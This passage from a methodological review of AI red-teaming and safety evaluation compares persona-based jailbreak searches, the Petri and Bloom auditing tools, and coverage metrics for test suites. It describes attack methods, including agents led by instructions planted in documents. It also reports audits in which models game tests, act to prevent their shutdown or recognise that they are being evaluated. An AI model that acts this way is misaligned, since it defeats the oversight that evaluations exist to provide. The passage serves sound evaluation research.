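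By the same calculation, restarting TAP would take 41 queries with Granite 3.3 8B, 32 with Kimi and 76 with Mixtral, all fewer than PCAP used. It would take clearly more only with Granite 4.0 H Tiny, at 166 compared with 136. These figures underestimate the queries TAP would need, since a goal that one run fails to achieve is likely to be difficult for the next run too. They still show that the high success rates alone are weak evidence that personas help.

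Morasso and colleagues also made a change unrelated to personas. They removed a line that PCAP's attacker instructions had inherited from TAP, and every PCAP result improved. With the line in place, PCAP achieved 81.2% of the goals with Granite 3.3 8B, less than TAP's 88.7%.

The main PCAP results come from the version without the line, but it is unclear whether the TAP baseline also omitted it. If TAP kept the line, the fair comparison is with the earlier PCAP runs, where PCAP had a higher yield per query than TAP for only two of the five attackers, Llama and Granite 4.0 H Tiny.

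An ablation measured the effects of personas and strategies separately by adding one component at a time to TAP. Adding only strategies raised the share of goals achieved by 34.7 percentage points with Llama and 7.3 with Granite 3.3 8B, but barely changed the number of successful prompts. Adding only personas raised the number of successful prompts per goal by 1.42 with Llama and 0.42 with Granite. Full PCAP raised the share of goals achieved by about 40 points with Llama and 10 with Granite, so strategies alone produced most of that gain.

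The extra prompts seem to come from the personas, but the ablation can't rule out the additional searches as the source, because the persona version ran six searches at once and no version ran six searches without personas. Morasso and colleagues estimated how repeated TAP runs would perform, using the yield of TAP's runs with Granite 3.3 8B as a reference. PCAP exceeded that reference with Llama, roughly matched it with Mixtral and fell below it with both Granite models. Adding personas raised Llama's yield per query further. With the Granite models, it mostly raised the number of queries, probably because small models wrote similar prompts for different personas.

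### Whether more successes mean more coverage

A search can raise its attack success rate by repeating the same successful prompts. Rainbow Teaming has a filter that discards a rewritten prompt if it is too similar to the original. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned the filter off, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are to each other, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused its best prompts in many cells of its grid. The grid looked just as full, so anyone comparing only success rates would have chosen the worse test suite.

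Something similar happened in one of the persona conditions. Using generated personas of ordinary users without RainbowPlus's categories gave a success rate of 0.21 against Qwen2.5-72B, about twice the baseline's 0.10. But diversity fell from 0.62 to 0.10 because the prompts had become nearly identical to the requests they started from.

PCAP's prompts also overlapped. In a separate run, Morasso and colleagues discarded candidates that were too similar in meaning to another, which removed 35% to 44% of them in each round, depending on the attacker. This cut queries by 32% to 48%. Successful prompts per goal fell from 2.98 to 2.15 with Llama, so some of the original successes were probably near-copies.

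Training a model on the discovered attacks also indicates how varied they are. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of their prompts. The attack success rate on 300 other prompts from separate runs of the same search fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still reached 39%. The 1,500 prompts evidently had enough in common that training on 1,200 taught the model to refuse nearly all the rest, but they did not cover all of its failures.

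PCAP's use of strategies is better evidence of variety. Successful TAP prompts relied heavily on one strategy, while PCAP's were spread more evenly across the list. However, much of this evenness comes from the design, because PCAP assigns strategies to personas at random and instructs the attacker to use them. The result shows that random assignment can usefully keep a search from concentrating on one method, but not that the resulting prompts exposed different weaknesses in the target.

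PersonaTeaming's success rate of 0.223 also cannot be meaningfully compared with PCAP's 97.3%. The first is the share of prompts that worked, while the second is the share of goals for which at least one prompt worked, which can approach 100% even if most prompts fail. When Morasso and colleagues counted individual prompts, only 3.7% to 8.0% of the candidates succeeded against GPT-OSS 120B.

Judges add further uncertainty. In a check on 100 responses, Samvelyan and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, nearly as often as two people agreed with each other (83%). The choice of judge can still change a result greatly. In one of their tests, with 1,000 prompts covering 100 harmful behaviors, one judge model counted 66 successes across 41 behaviors, while another counted eight across seven. In a test on cyberattacks, the automated judge scored every prompt as a success,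 while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%.

Morasso and colleagues compared their judge with one human on a subset of responses and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The judge and the target were both GPT-OSS 120B. Deng and colleagues likewise used GPT-4o as the judge and as one of the targets, and warned that such judges may be unreliable on subjective matters like bias against marginalized groups.

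A small bias in the judge could affect the closer results. The success rate for generated ordinary users was only 0.007 above the baseline. Wrongly flagging one more safe response in every hundred when a persona had shaped the prompt would account for the whole difference.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares randomly drawn personas with chosen ones. PersonaTeaming has no condition that draws a different persona at random for each prompt. Four of its conditions apply a single hand-written persona to every prompt, whether or not it fits, and the conditions with generated personas select them to fit each prompt. On GPT-4o, generated experts had a success rate of 0.23, between those of the two hand-written experts (0.18 and 0.28). The 2025 paper suggests that this result reflects an average over 200 different generated personas, in which case there is no sign that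 selecting personas for fit helped.

PCAP comes closer to random assignment. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, a shorter paper on the method by Morasso, Halimi and colleagues (2026), describes sampling personas and strategies from a randomized pool to avoid human bias. But a model writes the personas, using demographic details supplied by software. The model creates two characters each time, one benign and one with questionable morals, and the program keeps only the second. The experiments also don't test personas that an expert or a model chose for the goal.

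A comparison that could settle the question would have four arms with the same target models, starting requests and judge:

- **No personas**, but as many parallel searches as the other arms. This would reveal how much comes from extra attempts.
- **Random personas**, drawn from an attribute table and assigned to requests by a random number generator.
- **Expert-written personas**, from people who know the application and its users.
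- **Model-chosen personas**, selected to fit each request as in PersonaTeaming.

Every arm would need the same total budget, including the model calls that write and score personas. The budget also has to include expert time, since an expert might spend an hour on something a generator does in a second. The experiment should pair each persona with several requests and each request with several personas, so that an easy request doesn't make one persona look effective.

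The main result should be the number of distinct failure modes. People who don't know which arm each transcript came from would group the failures from all four arms into a single list of modes, then count how many each arm found and how many only that arm found. Deng and colleagues recommend also reporting the personas that failed to elicit harm, so that the results describe a population of users rather than rank dangerous identities. This is especially important for the random arm, where each persona has a known chance of selection and the unsuccessful personas are needed to estimate a rate.

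The closest existing evidence comes from STELLAR, which varied features of the messages instead of whole personas. In its safety tests, evolutionary search found more failures than random drawing, but fewer kinds of failure on most models. By analogy, model-chosen personas might find more failures, while random ones find more kinds. This is a guess, because a language model may write similar messages for different random personas, and the target would then see little of their variety.

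The experiment would need many more personas than the hand-written conditions in PersonaTeaming, which had one each. If the true success rates in two arms were 0.153 and 0.223, as for the baseline and generated experts, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 485 independent prompts per arm. With ten prompts per persona and an intra-persona correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so each arm would need about 1,360 prompts, or 136 personas. Detecting the 0.007 difference between the baseline and generated ordinary users would take more than 40,000 independent prompts per arm.

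## Evaluations with generated users and scenarios

Red teamers count successful attacks, but most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it. Testers can measure how a model treats these users by changing who the user appears to be in an existing benchmark, or by having a model invent both the user and the situation.

### Benchmark questions in other people's words

In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite three benchmarks in the styles of 1,200 personas. They began with 100 descriptions from PersonaHub, choosing the first at random and each later one for how much new wording it added. They then made 12 versions of each description by adding a native language, a level of education, an age range, or a category of gender and sexual identity, with three options for each.

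The rewriting model had to keep all the information, add nothing, and decline if it could not rewrite a text properly. A model also checked whether the new text still contained the answer, and the team discarded questions that failed. Because rewriting can damage a text in any style, the team also had the questions rewritten in standard American English and used those versions as the main comparison.

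Ten open models, with 1 billion to 109 billion parameters, then answered the questions. The table shows the spread between personas as a range, from the least sensitive model to the most sensitive. The gap is between the best and worst quarters of personas, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Task | Spread between personas | Gap, best to worst quarter | Scores for Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
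| CoQA | Questions about a text | 27–55% | 20 points | 0.14 → 0.12 |
| CosmosQA | Common-sense multiple choice | 9–46% | 11 points | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| DS-1000 | Data-analysis code | 43–80% | 28 points | 0.18 → 0.12 |

The gaps must be differences in relative change, since a model that solves 18% of the coding tasks can't lose 28 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost six points on those tasks, a third of its score.

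Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring personas shows a gap even when style has no effect, because some personas do badly by chance. If style does have an effect, different models should do badly with the same personas. They did on CoQA, where the correlation between models was 0.84. The correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 and only 0.07 on CosmosQA, where much of the gap could be due to chance.

Fourteen personas were in the worst quarter on all three benchmarks for at least six of the ten models. Nine of them had not finished high school, and four were elderly. Adding different attributes to one base persona changed accuracy by up to 0.12, compared with a range of 0.09 across all 100 base personas. This suggests that including education in an attribute table is more useful than including a long list of occupations and hobbies.

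The ten models may also agree because they all read the same rewritten texts. If the rewriting model blurred a detail while imitating someone with little schooling, all ten would score lower. The check should catch such cases, but the two models that performed it gave different verdicts about 15% of the time. Including the disputed rewrites usually lowered scores further, so poor rewrites do affect the results, and some may have passed the check.

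The personas also wrote more correctly than many real users, because the instructions required correct grammar and common vocabulary. That rules out misspelled messages like those of the man asking about warfarin. Each version added only one attribute, so the study didn't test combinations, such as an elderly person who also has little schooling and a different native language. Truong and colleagues say that the personas reveal models' assumptions about how groups write, not how those groups write.

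### How Petri and Bloom make tests

Many safety questions, such as whether a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, have no answer key and require a whole conversation to test. Anthropic has released two open-source tools, Petri and Bloom, that generate such conversations.

In Anthropic's Petri, a researcher starts a test by writing a *seed instruction*, a short description of what to test. From the seed, an auditor model invents the user, writes the system prompt, and talks to the target model while simulating the results of any tools. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different message. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

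The library had 111 seeds at its release in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70. The current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170. Meridian Labs now develops the tool with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

Researchers write seeds by brainstorming possible behaviors, reading about real incidents and talking to colleagues, then drop ideas that seem redundant or uninformative. The researchers therefore choose the situations, and the auditor model chooses the person in each one. Because neither is sampled with known probabilities, the scores can't estimate a failure rate among users. Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on the number of seeds that could bring out each behavior, a number it calls "largely arbitrary", and it uses the scores mainly to compare models.

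*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of one behavior. A model analyzes the description and any example conversations, then writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target. Next, a model plays the user and any tools in every scenario, and a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appeared. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

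The elicitation rate also doesn't measure how often real users would see the behavior, because the simulated user is trying to bring it out and can stop once it succeeds. In one test of whether a model favors itself when judging, conversations could run for up to 25 turns, and the simulator ended 45% of them early because it had succeeded.

To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten odd traits, such as flattering users. Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from the originals. The tenth trait was self-promotion, which the original model already showed about as often. The experiment shows that Bloom can detect a trait a model has been told to display. It is weaker evidence that Bloom can detect failures that appear only with particular users, such as those with basic English.

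### Diversity settings and named variations

Bloom's diversity setting controls how many separate scenarios a test suite contains. For a suite of 50 tests with diversity set to 0.2, a model writes ten scenarios and then four slightly altered versions of each.

Fifty tests of this kind provide less information than 50 unrelated ones. If results from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the suite would be equivalent to about 28 independent tests by the design-effect formula. The correlation may well be higher, since Gupta and colleagues found that some scenarios nearly always bring out a behavior and others nearly never do. With a correlation of 0.5, the suite would be equivalent to about 17 independent tests.

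A low setting can still help a tester check whether a failure depends on small details. But scenarios with middling scores gave inconsistent results even when Gupta and colleagues reran them unchanged, and the altered versions showed a similar pattern. If one version in five fails, the failure may therefore be unrelated to what changed in that version.

*Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs' later edition of Bloom that runs on Petri's software, replaces these unspecified changes with named ones. A "noise" variation changes something trivial, such as the user's name, and an "emotional pressure" variation adds urgency or desperation. Testers can also define new variations, such as a user who claims to be a manager and expects obedience. Five scenarios with two variations each produce 15 tests, because the original scenarios also run.

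This is close to an attribute table. A tester could define "basic English" and "plays down symptoms" as variations and compare every scenario with and without each one. But each variation changes only one thing, so the two would never occur together unless someone defined the combination as a third variation.

### The model that writes the scenarios leaves its mark

Gupta and colleagues tested how much Bloom's scenarios depend on the model that writes them. They asked for 100 scenarios that would reveal political bias in a target model, and repeated the request with four models as the writer.

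GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions. Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy.

Small changes to the setup also affected the questions. Adding two slanted examples, one from each side, produced more slanted questions in both directions. Letting the writer consult the two parties' websites made the questions neutral and heavily focused on policy. A target that leans left only when a user's question does could look biased in one suite and balanced in another.

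None of the setups produced many cultural questions, another category in the classification. Pooling the four models' questions would have balanced the slant somewhat, but cultural questions would still have been scarce.

In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios fixed and changed only the model that simulated the user. One target had been altered to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. With most simulators, it scored about six points higher than the original model, but with GPT-5 it scored only one point higher. A tester who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the trait was barely present. However, the team found GPT-5 the best at imitating complex technical environments.

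Drawing attributes outside the model deals with the first problem. A table can specify that a third of the questions are conservative, a third neutral and a third Democratic, and that a third of each group is about culture. The model then chooses only the wording. Gupta and colleagues did not try this, but the models that Amidei and colleagues studied preserved the traits they were given, so it should work for any attribute in the table. Petri accepts seeds from a file, so a program could write one seed for each random draw, and the auditor would no longer choose the person.

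The second problem remains, because a model still has to play each persona the table produces. A tester can add the simulator to the table as an attribute and draw it at random for each conversation. If the failure rate varies greatly between simulators, the test is measuring the simulators as well as the target.

### Tests that look like tests

A random draw may combine details that rarely occur together, and a capable target model may treat an odd combination as a sign that it is being tested. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the test will understate the failure rate, perhaps most of all for the unusual users the random draw was meant to reach.

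*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examines how easily a model can distinguish a test from real use. A judge model compares a transcript from a Petri audit with one from real use and picks the more realistic of the two. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so a judge that could not tell them apart would give 50%.

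The audits tested for *reward hacking*, which here means changing a test so that broken code seems to pass. The auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug and told it not to touch the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. With standard Petri, the win rate over 50 audits was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use system prompts, tool definitions and code from real projects. The judge also criticized these audits as "too clean" much less often.

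The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but with 50 audits per condition, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points. Kissane and colleagues also note that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain, and 32.8% is still well short of 50%.

Using real resources doesn't help if the situation itself seems contrived. In another scenario, the target learned that a newer model would replace it and had a chance to prevent its own shutdown. Even with real resources, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the seed to make the story more plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real resources raised it only to 19.3%.

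Petri 2.0 tried to remove avoidable clues that the target was being tested, such as users who behave implausibly. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and flags any that seem unrealistic for rewriting. Anthropic also revised the seeds, adding specific names and places and making opportunities for bad behavior less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together led to a median reduction of 47.3% in the rate at which the target mentioned being tested, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone.

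For most targets, rates of misbehavior stayed about the same. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but apparently because they overlooked the subtler opportunities to do so. A more realistic test can therefore find fewer failures because the target never reaches the point where it could fail.

The classifier poses a risk for randomized personas because it assesses plausibility and may cause the auditor to rewrite an unusual user's messages until they sound typical. Filters for improbable personas create a similar problem by removing the people a stress test needs. The classifier is off by default in the current versions of Petri and Bloom. A tester who turns it on should record which personas it affects.

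The problem has grown with newer models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

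Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 also examined the model's internal activity, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

### Whether unusual users arouse suspicion

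In a side experiment, Kissane and colleagues had the judge, Sonnet 4.5, compare pairs of real conversations for realism. Ten were coding sessions, and the rest came from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. Ten of the WildChat conversations contained harmful requests, and ten involved users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Sonnet 4.5 rated the harmful conversations least realistic, those with unusual or vulnerable users in the middle, and the coding sessions most realistic.

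So a real person in an odd situation can look like a test. The bias was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, which suggests different models treat different features as clues. The groups were small, though, and differed in more than the user, since a coding session is very different from a chat about a personal crisis. The judge was also explicitly looking for tests. When Kissane and colleagues instead had Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answer harmful WildChat messages directly, the models mentioned a possible test only about 1% of the time.

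None of these experiments has ordinary and unusual users make the same request. A direct test would pair one medical question with personas from two sources, one that preserves realistic combinations of attributes and one that draws each attribute independently. If the target mentions being tested more often with the second group, the unrealistic combinations are the cause. Petri Bloom already scores every conversation for realism and for the target's awareness of being tested, so anyone who runs it with randomized personas could make a first comparison by grouping those scores by attribute.

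When Gupta and colleagues removed conversations with high scores for unrealism, invalidity or evaluation awareness from one set of 150, the elicitation rate rose slightly. With randomized personas, the same filter could remove mostly unusual users, so testers should be careful about using it.

### Sampling real conversations instead

Another option is to start with real user messages, but showing them to an auditor model as examples may not be enough. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor many messages from vulnerable WildChat users to imitate, its messages became hardly more realistic.

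In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used real messages directly. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, removed the final reply from each, and had five OpenAI models each write a new one. A judge model checked the new replies for 19 kinds of failure, such as fabricated facts. Because Sheahan and Carroll both work with OpenAI's data, they could compare the results with failure rates in actual ChatGPT use, which they estimated from at least 200,000 conversations per model.

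For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, so a true rate of 0.1% might come out as 0.03% or 0.3%. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the true rate. That is too imprecise for a safety guarantee but good enough to separate common failures from rare ones. Although the conversations were two to three years old, they still revealed a quirk of one new model, GPT-5.1, which had learned to use web search as a calculator. The quirk appeared at about the rate seen in real use.

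The method did much worse on six kinds of failure involving tools and long tasks, such as misreporting completed work. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found any problem in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in a published Petri comparison, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.973. This may be because a single broad quality affects both everyday and high-stakes behavior, or because common faults, such as hallucination, dominate Petri's average. If the second explanation is right, a model's average score is a poor measure of the rare failures that the seeds were written to expose, and testers have to look at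 the results of individual seeds.

Real conversations contain spelling mistakes, half-explained problems and real combinations of traits, including ones that no designer would list. Their proportions are also roughly realistic, which helps testers estimate rates but not find rare problems. If one user in 4,000 is over 65, has basic English and is in a rush, a sample of 1,000 conversations has only a 22% chance of including such a user. Even 100,000 conversations would include only about 25, and the tester might not recognize them, because few people state their age in a chat. The data also leaves out people who avoid chatbots or don't agree to share their chats, and all potential users of a product that hasn't launched yet.

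A fixed conversation also can't adapt to the new model's replies. If a reply misleads the user, the test ends there, whereas a simulated user could follow the advice or argue with it. Randomized personas allow this, and they let the tester include rare users as often as necessary and reweight the results later. But they lack whatever the table omits, and their messages still sound like the model that wrote them.

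A tester can also combine the two by having a model rewrite a request from a real conversation for a randomly drawn persona. A check like the one Truong and colleagues used can confirm that the rewrite preserves the content of the request. The tasks would then come from real users and the personas from the table.

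## Which coverage measures are meaningful

Testers use coverage scores to choose between test suites, often before running them. A coverage measure is useful if higher-scoring suites expose more distinct failure modes in the target model than lower-scoring suites of the same size and cost. The count of failure modes must not depend on the measure.

Comparing suites of different sizes can make a useless coverage measure look good. Larger suites score higher on most coverage measures and also find more failures, so the two rise together even if coverage contributes nothing. The comparison is also circular if a tester sorts failures into the same categories that define coverage, because a suite spread over many categories will then find many kinds of failure almost by definition.

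A tester who already has a large pool of graded conversations can check a coverage measure with little extra work. For example, a program can draw 1,000 suites of 100 conversations from a pool of 5,000, calculate each suite's score on the measure, and count the failure modes in it. If the scores and counts are unrelated, there is little point in raising the score. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Paglieri and colleagues ran this kind of check on their measures of persona variety.

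### What software engineers learned from code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that run during testing. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes studied whether it predicts how many errors a test suite detects in Java programs. They drew random suites of fixed sizes from existing tests and counted how many planted errors each suite caught. Larger suites caught many more errors. But among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and errors caught was low to moderate, according to *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021). *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) quotes their conclusion: "High levels of coverage do not indicate that a test suite is effective."

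Other studies disagree about how closely coverage correlates with effectiveness. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reviews a study of two systems that found a moderate correlation in one and a strong correlation in the other. It also reports that, across whole projects, coverage had no significant correlation with the number of bugs found after release.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the 2014 study with tests written by language models. Eleven models wrote about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Across suites pooled from all the models, most correlations between coverage and real bugs caught were between 0.37 and 0.48. Among suites from a single model, they were typically below 0.2.

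Coverage was more informative for comparing models. Models whose tests covered more branches also caught more planted errors, with a correlation of 0.82, or 0.78 when every suite had ten tests. These correlations rest on only 13 data points from 11 models, some of them run both with and without reasoning. Models that wrote more tests did not catch noticeably more errors.

The same distinction could apply to personas. A coverage score might help a tester choose between two persona generators but not between two suites from the same generator.

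Zhao and colleagues also found that coverage became unreliable when the code they gave the models already contained the bug. A test can run a faulty line and count its wrong result as correct. Similarly, adding the persona of a man with basic English doesn't improve a suite if the judge model can't detect dangerous advice to him.

*Neuron coverage* applies the idea to neural networks, counting a neuron as covered if at least one test activates it above a set threshold. Guo and colleagues explain that testers use such measures both to generate new inputs and to choose which inputs are worth labeling. Both uses assume that exercising more of a network's behavior makes errors more likely to appear, but this is disputed.

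Code coverage is better justified than neuron coverage in one respect. A faulty statement can't cause a failure unless it runs, so a test suite that never runs it will miss the fault. A network's errors seldom come from a single neuron, and a dangerous answer may activate much the same neurons as a safe one, so an uncovered neuron is weak evidence of a missed failure.

### Variety in the wording

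Self-BLEU, which several red-teaming studies report, is based on BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU calculates what share of a text's word sequences, from one to four words long, also appear in a reference text. It combines the four shares with a geometric mean and penalizes texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each prompt in a suite against all the others and averages the results. A score of 0 means the prompts share no wording, and 1 means they are copies.

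Two suites of two messages show how it can mislead.

| First message | Second message | Self-BLEU | Dangers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | Can I take ibuprofen with lithium? | 0.76 | 2 |
| Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin? | Is Advil safe alongside my blood thinner? | 0 | 1 |

In the first suite, the two messages share five of their six words, four of five word pairs, three of four triples and two of three four-word sequences. The geometric mean of those proportions is 0.76. Yet the messages test separate dangers, since ibuprofen can also raise lithium to toxic levels. The second suite has a perfect score because its messages share no words, but both ask the same question, since Advil is a brand of ibuprofen.

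Paraphrases are useful because a chatbot might recognize "ibuprofen" and miss "Advil", and personas vary the wording partly to expose such failures. Self-BLEU is also good at detecting when a search keeps reusing its best prompts, as Rainbow Teaming did without its filter.

Embedding measures are meant to capture meaning. An encoder model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 1 when the texts are unrelated. A good encoder would place the two messages about warfarin close together, which would correct the mistake in the second suite. But it would probably also place the warfarin and lithium messages close together, since they differ by one word.

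The average distance between pairs also hides repetition. A suite with 50 copies of one message and 50 copies of an unrelated one has an average distance of 0.51, although it contains only two messages. The *Vendi score* avoids this by estimating the effective number of different texts. For k texts, a program puts the cosine similarities of all pairs in a k × k table, divides every entry by k, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ_i, which add up to 1. The score is

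VS = exp(−Σ λ_i · ln λ_i).

The Vendi score of a suite of k texts ranges from 1, when all the texts are identical, to k, when they are completely unrelated. A suite containing 50 copies each of two unrelated texts therefore scores 2, and two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.9 score 1.22. Because the maximum depends on k, scores are comparable only between suites of equal size.

### Coverage of a taxonomy

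Taxonomy coverage is the share of listed categories for which a suite contains at least one test or, in many red-teaming studies, at least one successful attack. The choice of categories and weights can change the figure greatly, as HarmBench's 25% and 80% showed. Another problem arises when researchers use the same taxonomy to guide the search and to score it.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) faced this problem. The system attacks agents by planting instructions in documents and web pages they read. It writes an attack for every entry in a published taxonomy of 34 techniques, such as claiming authority or switching languages. Damianakis and Psounis then use the same taxonomy to measure how varied the successful attacks are, so high coverage could just reflect how AutoPI wrote its attacks.

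To reduce this risk, Damianakis and Psounis used three separate calls to a labeling model to assign techniques to each successful attack. The model was given only the attack's text, not the name of the system that wrote it. They also compared samples of equal size and added two embedding measures that don't use the taxonomy. They masked each attack's goal before embedding it, so that the embeddings would reflect the attack's method rather than its goal. The table compares AutoPI with three other automated attackers and one fixed template, all used against the same open model. Every column except the first uses 98 successful attacks per attacker.

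| Attacker | Techniques, all successes | Techniques, 98 successes | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | 31 | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| Fixed template | 5 | 5.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

AutoPI's lead over PIMiner fell from nine techniques to 2.5 at equal sample size, probably because many of AutoPI's extra techniques rarely succeed. The two scored about the same on the embedding measures, and PIMiner scored higher with a second encoder. On the harder scenarios, which the fixed template couldn't break, AutoPI led on techniques and on both embedding measures with either encoder. The circularity checks therefore support a real advantage for AutoPI, but a smaller one than in the raw count.

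Another weakness, shown in the last row, is that a single text can receive several labels. The fixed template changes only in the goal inserted into it, so its Vendi score is 1, but it still covers five techniques.

The number of labels per text can reverse a coverage ranking. On a smaller benchmark, each successful PIMiner attack carried an average of 5.2 technique labels, compared with 1.6 for AutoPI. Samples of eight attacks covered 16.9 techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for AutoPI. On the main benchmark, PIMiner also covered more techniques in samples of eight (14.3 to 10.1), and AutoPI led only in samples of about 60 attacks or more. A tester should therefore compare coverage at several sample sizes.

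These checks still fall short of the standard for a useful measure. They equalize the number of successes but not the number or cost of attempts. They also count attack techniques rather than kinds of failure, and two techniques may make an agent send the same phishing link.

Coverage that counts only successful attacks also rises when the target model is less safe. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage over 112 pairs, each combining one of 14 safety policies with one of eight languages. An attacker model writes 10,000 prompts for each pair, and the pair counts as covered if more than 1,000 different prompts succeed. Hu and colleagues point out that high coverage can mean either a better attack method or a less safe target. Coverage would be 0% for a perfectly safe model, however thorough the tests were, and a pair with 900 successful prompts would count as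 uncovered.

AutoPI's results show the same pattern. Its successful attacks covered 31 techniques against the open model, Qwen3.6-35B, and nine against Claude Haiku 5.5, which resisted nearly all attacks. Part of that drop may be because Haiku was tested on fewer scenarios and with a stricter labeling rule. If evaluators reported both the share of categories they tried and the share in which the model failed, readers could tell whether a low figure came from a narrow test suite or a safe model.

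To avoid counting near-copies, Jailbreak-Zero also requires that prompts share few word pairs. This rule would count the two paraphrases about warfarin as different prompts, but the warfarin and lithium questions as one. Hu and colleagues partly compensate by separately counting the topics among the successful prompts. They note that a search can raise its coverage by relying on a few effective strategies, which lowers the topic count.

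### Coverage of attribute combinations

Anyone with the attribute table and the list of personas can easily verify a t-way coverage figure by recalculating it. However, the figure describes only the values assigned to the personas, and persona collapse can keep those values out of the messages.

Pair coverage also depends on how finely the table divides people. With four values per attribute, 16 random personas cover about 64% of the pairs. If the tester merges the values so that each attribute has only two, the same number of personas covers about 99%, even though the suite hasn't improved. The tester also can no longer tell whether the suite includes people with basic English, because they are grouped with everyone else who is less than fluent.

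*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* examined whether such figures predict how many faults a test suite finds. The researchers generated more than 270,000 suites for eight open-source programs, including the Linux kernel, in 32 test scenarios. For each measure, they calculated R², the share of the variation in the number of faults found that the measure accounts for.

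Three-way coverage did best overall, with an average R² of 0.59. One-way coverage soon reaches 100% and then can't be used to distinguish suites, while coverage of larger combinations is so low in small suites that it barely differs between them. The R² for three-way coverage varied widely, from below 0.1 in two scenarios for the compression program gzip to above 0.9 in two for the search program grep.

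These results do not separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size, because each calculation pooled suites of 2 to 50 tests. Larger suites cover more combinations and find more faults, so some correlation is inevitable. In randomly generated suites, the average distance between tests has the same expected value for 2 tests as for 50, and its average R² was only 0.03. This suggests that size may explain much of the correlation for the other measures.

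In suites built to keep tests far apart, the average distance had an R² of 0.47, but R² doesn't show the direction of a relationship. The first few tests in such a suite differ greatly, and the average distance falls as the suite grows. The suites with the largest average distances were therefore probably the small ones, which found the fewest faults.

For three of the programs, the results are also partly circular. The researchers defined each fault in these programs by certain combinations of values and counted it as found if a test included one of them, so a measure of combinations covered would almost inevitably predict fault detection.

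Recalculating R² within each suite size would give a fairer comparison, and the data allow it because the researchers generated 100 suites of each size for most scenarios. Until someone does this, the study is moderate evidence for using three-way coverage in conventional software and weak evidence for using it with personas. Four-way testing and random drawing performed almost equally in STELLAR, whose setting is closer to personas.

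### Counting new failure modes

Testers can also measure discovery directly by running the tests, grouping the failures into modes, and plotting the number of distinct modes against the number of tests. They can draw this *discovery curve* only after running and judging the tests, but it shows the outcome that a useful coverage measure would predict.

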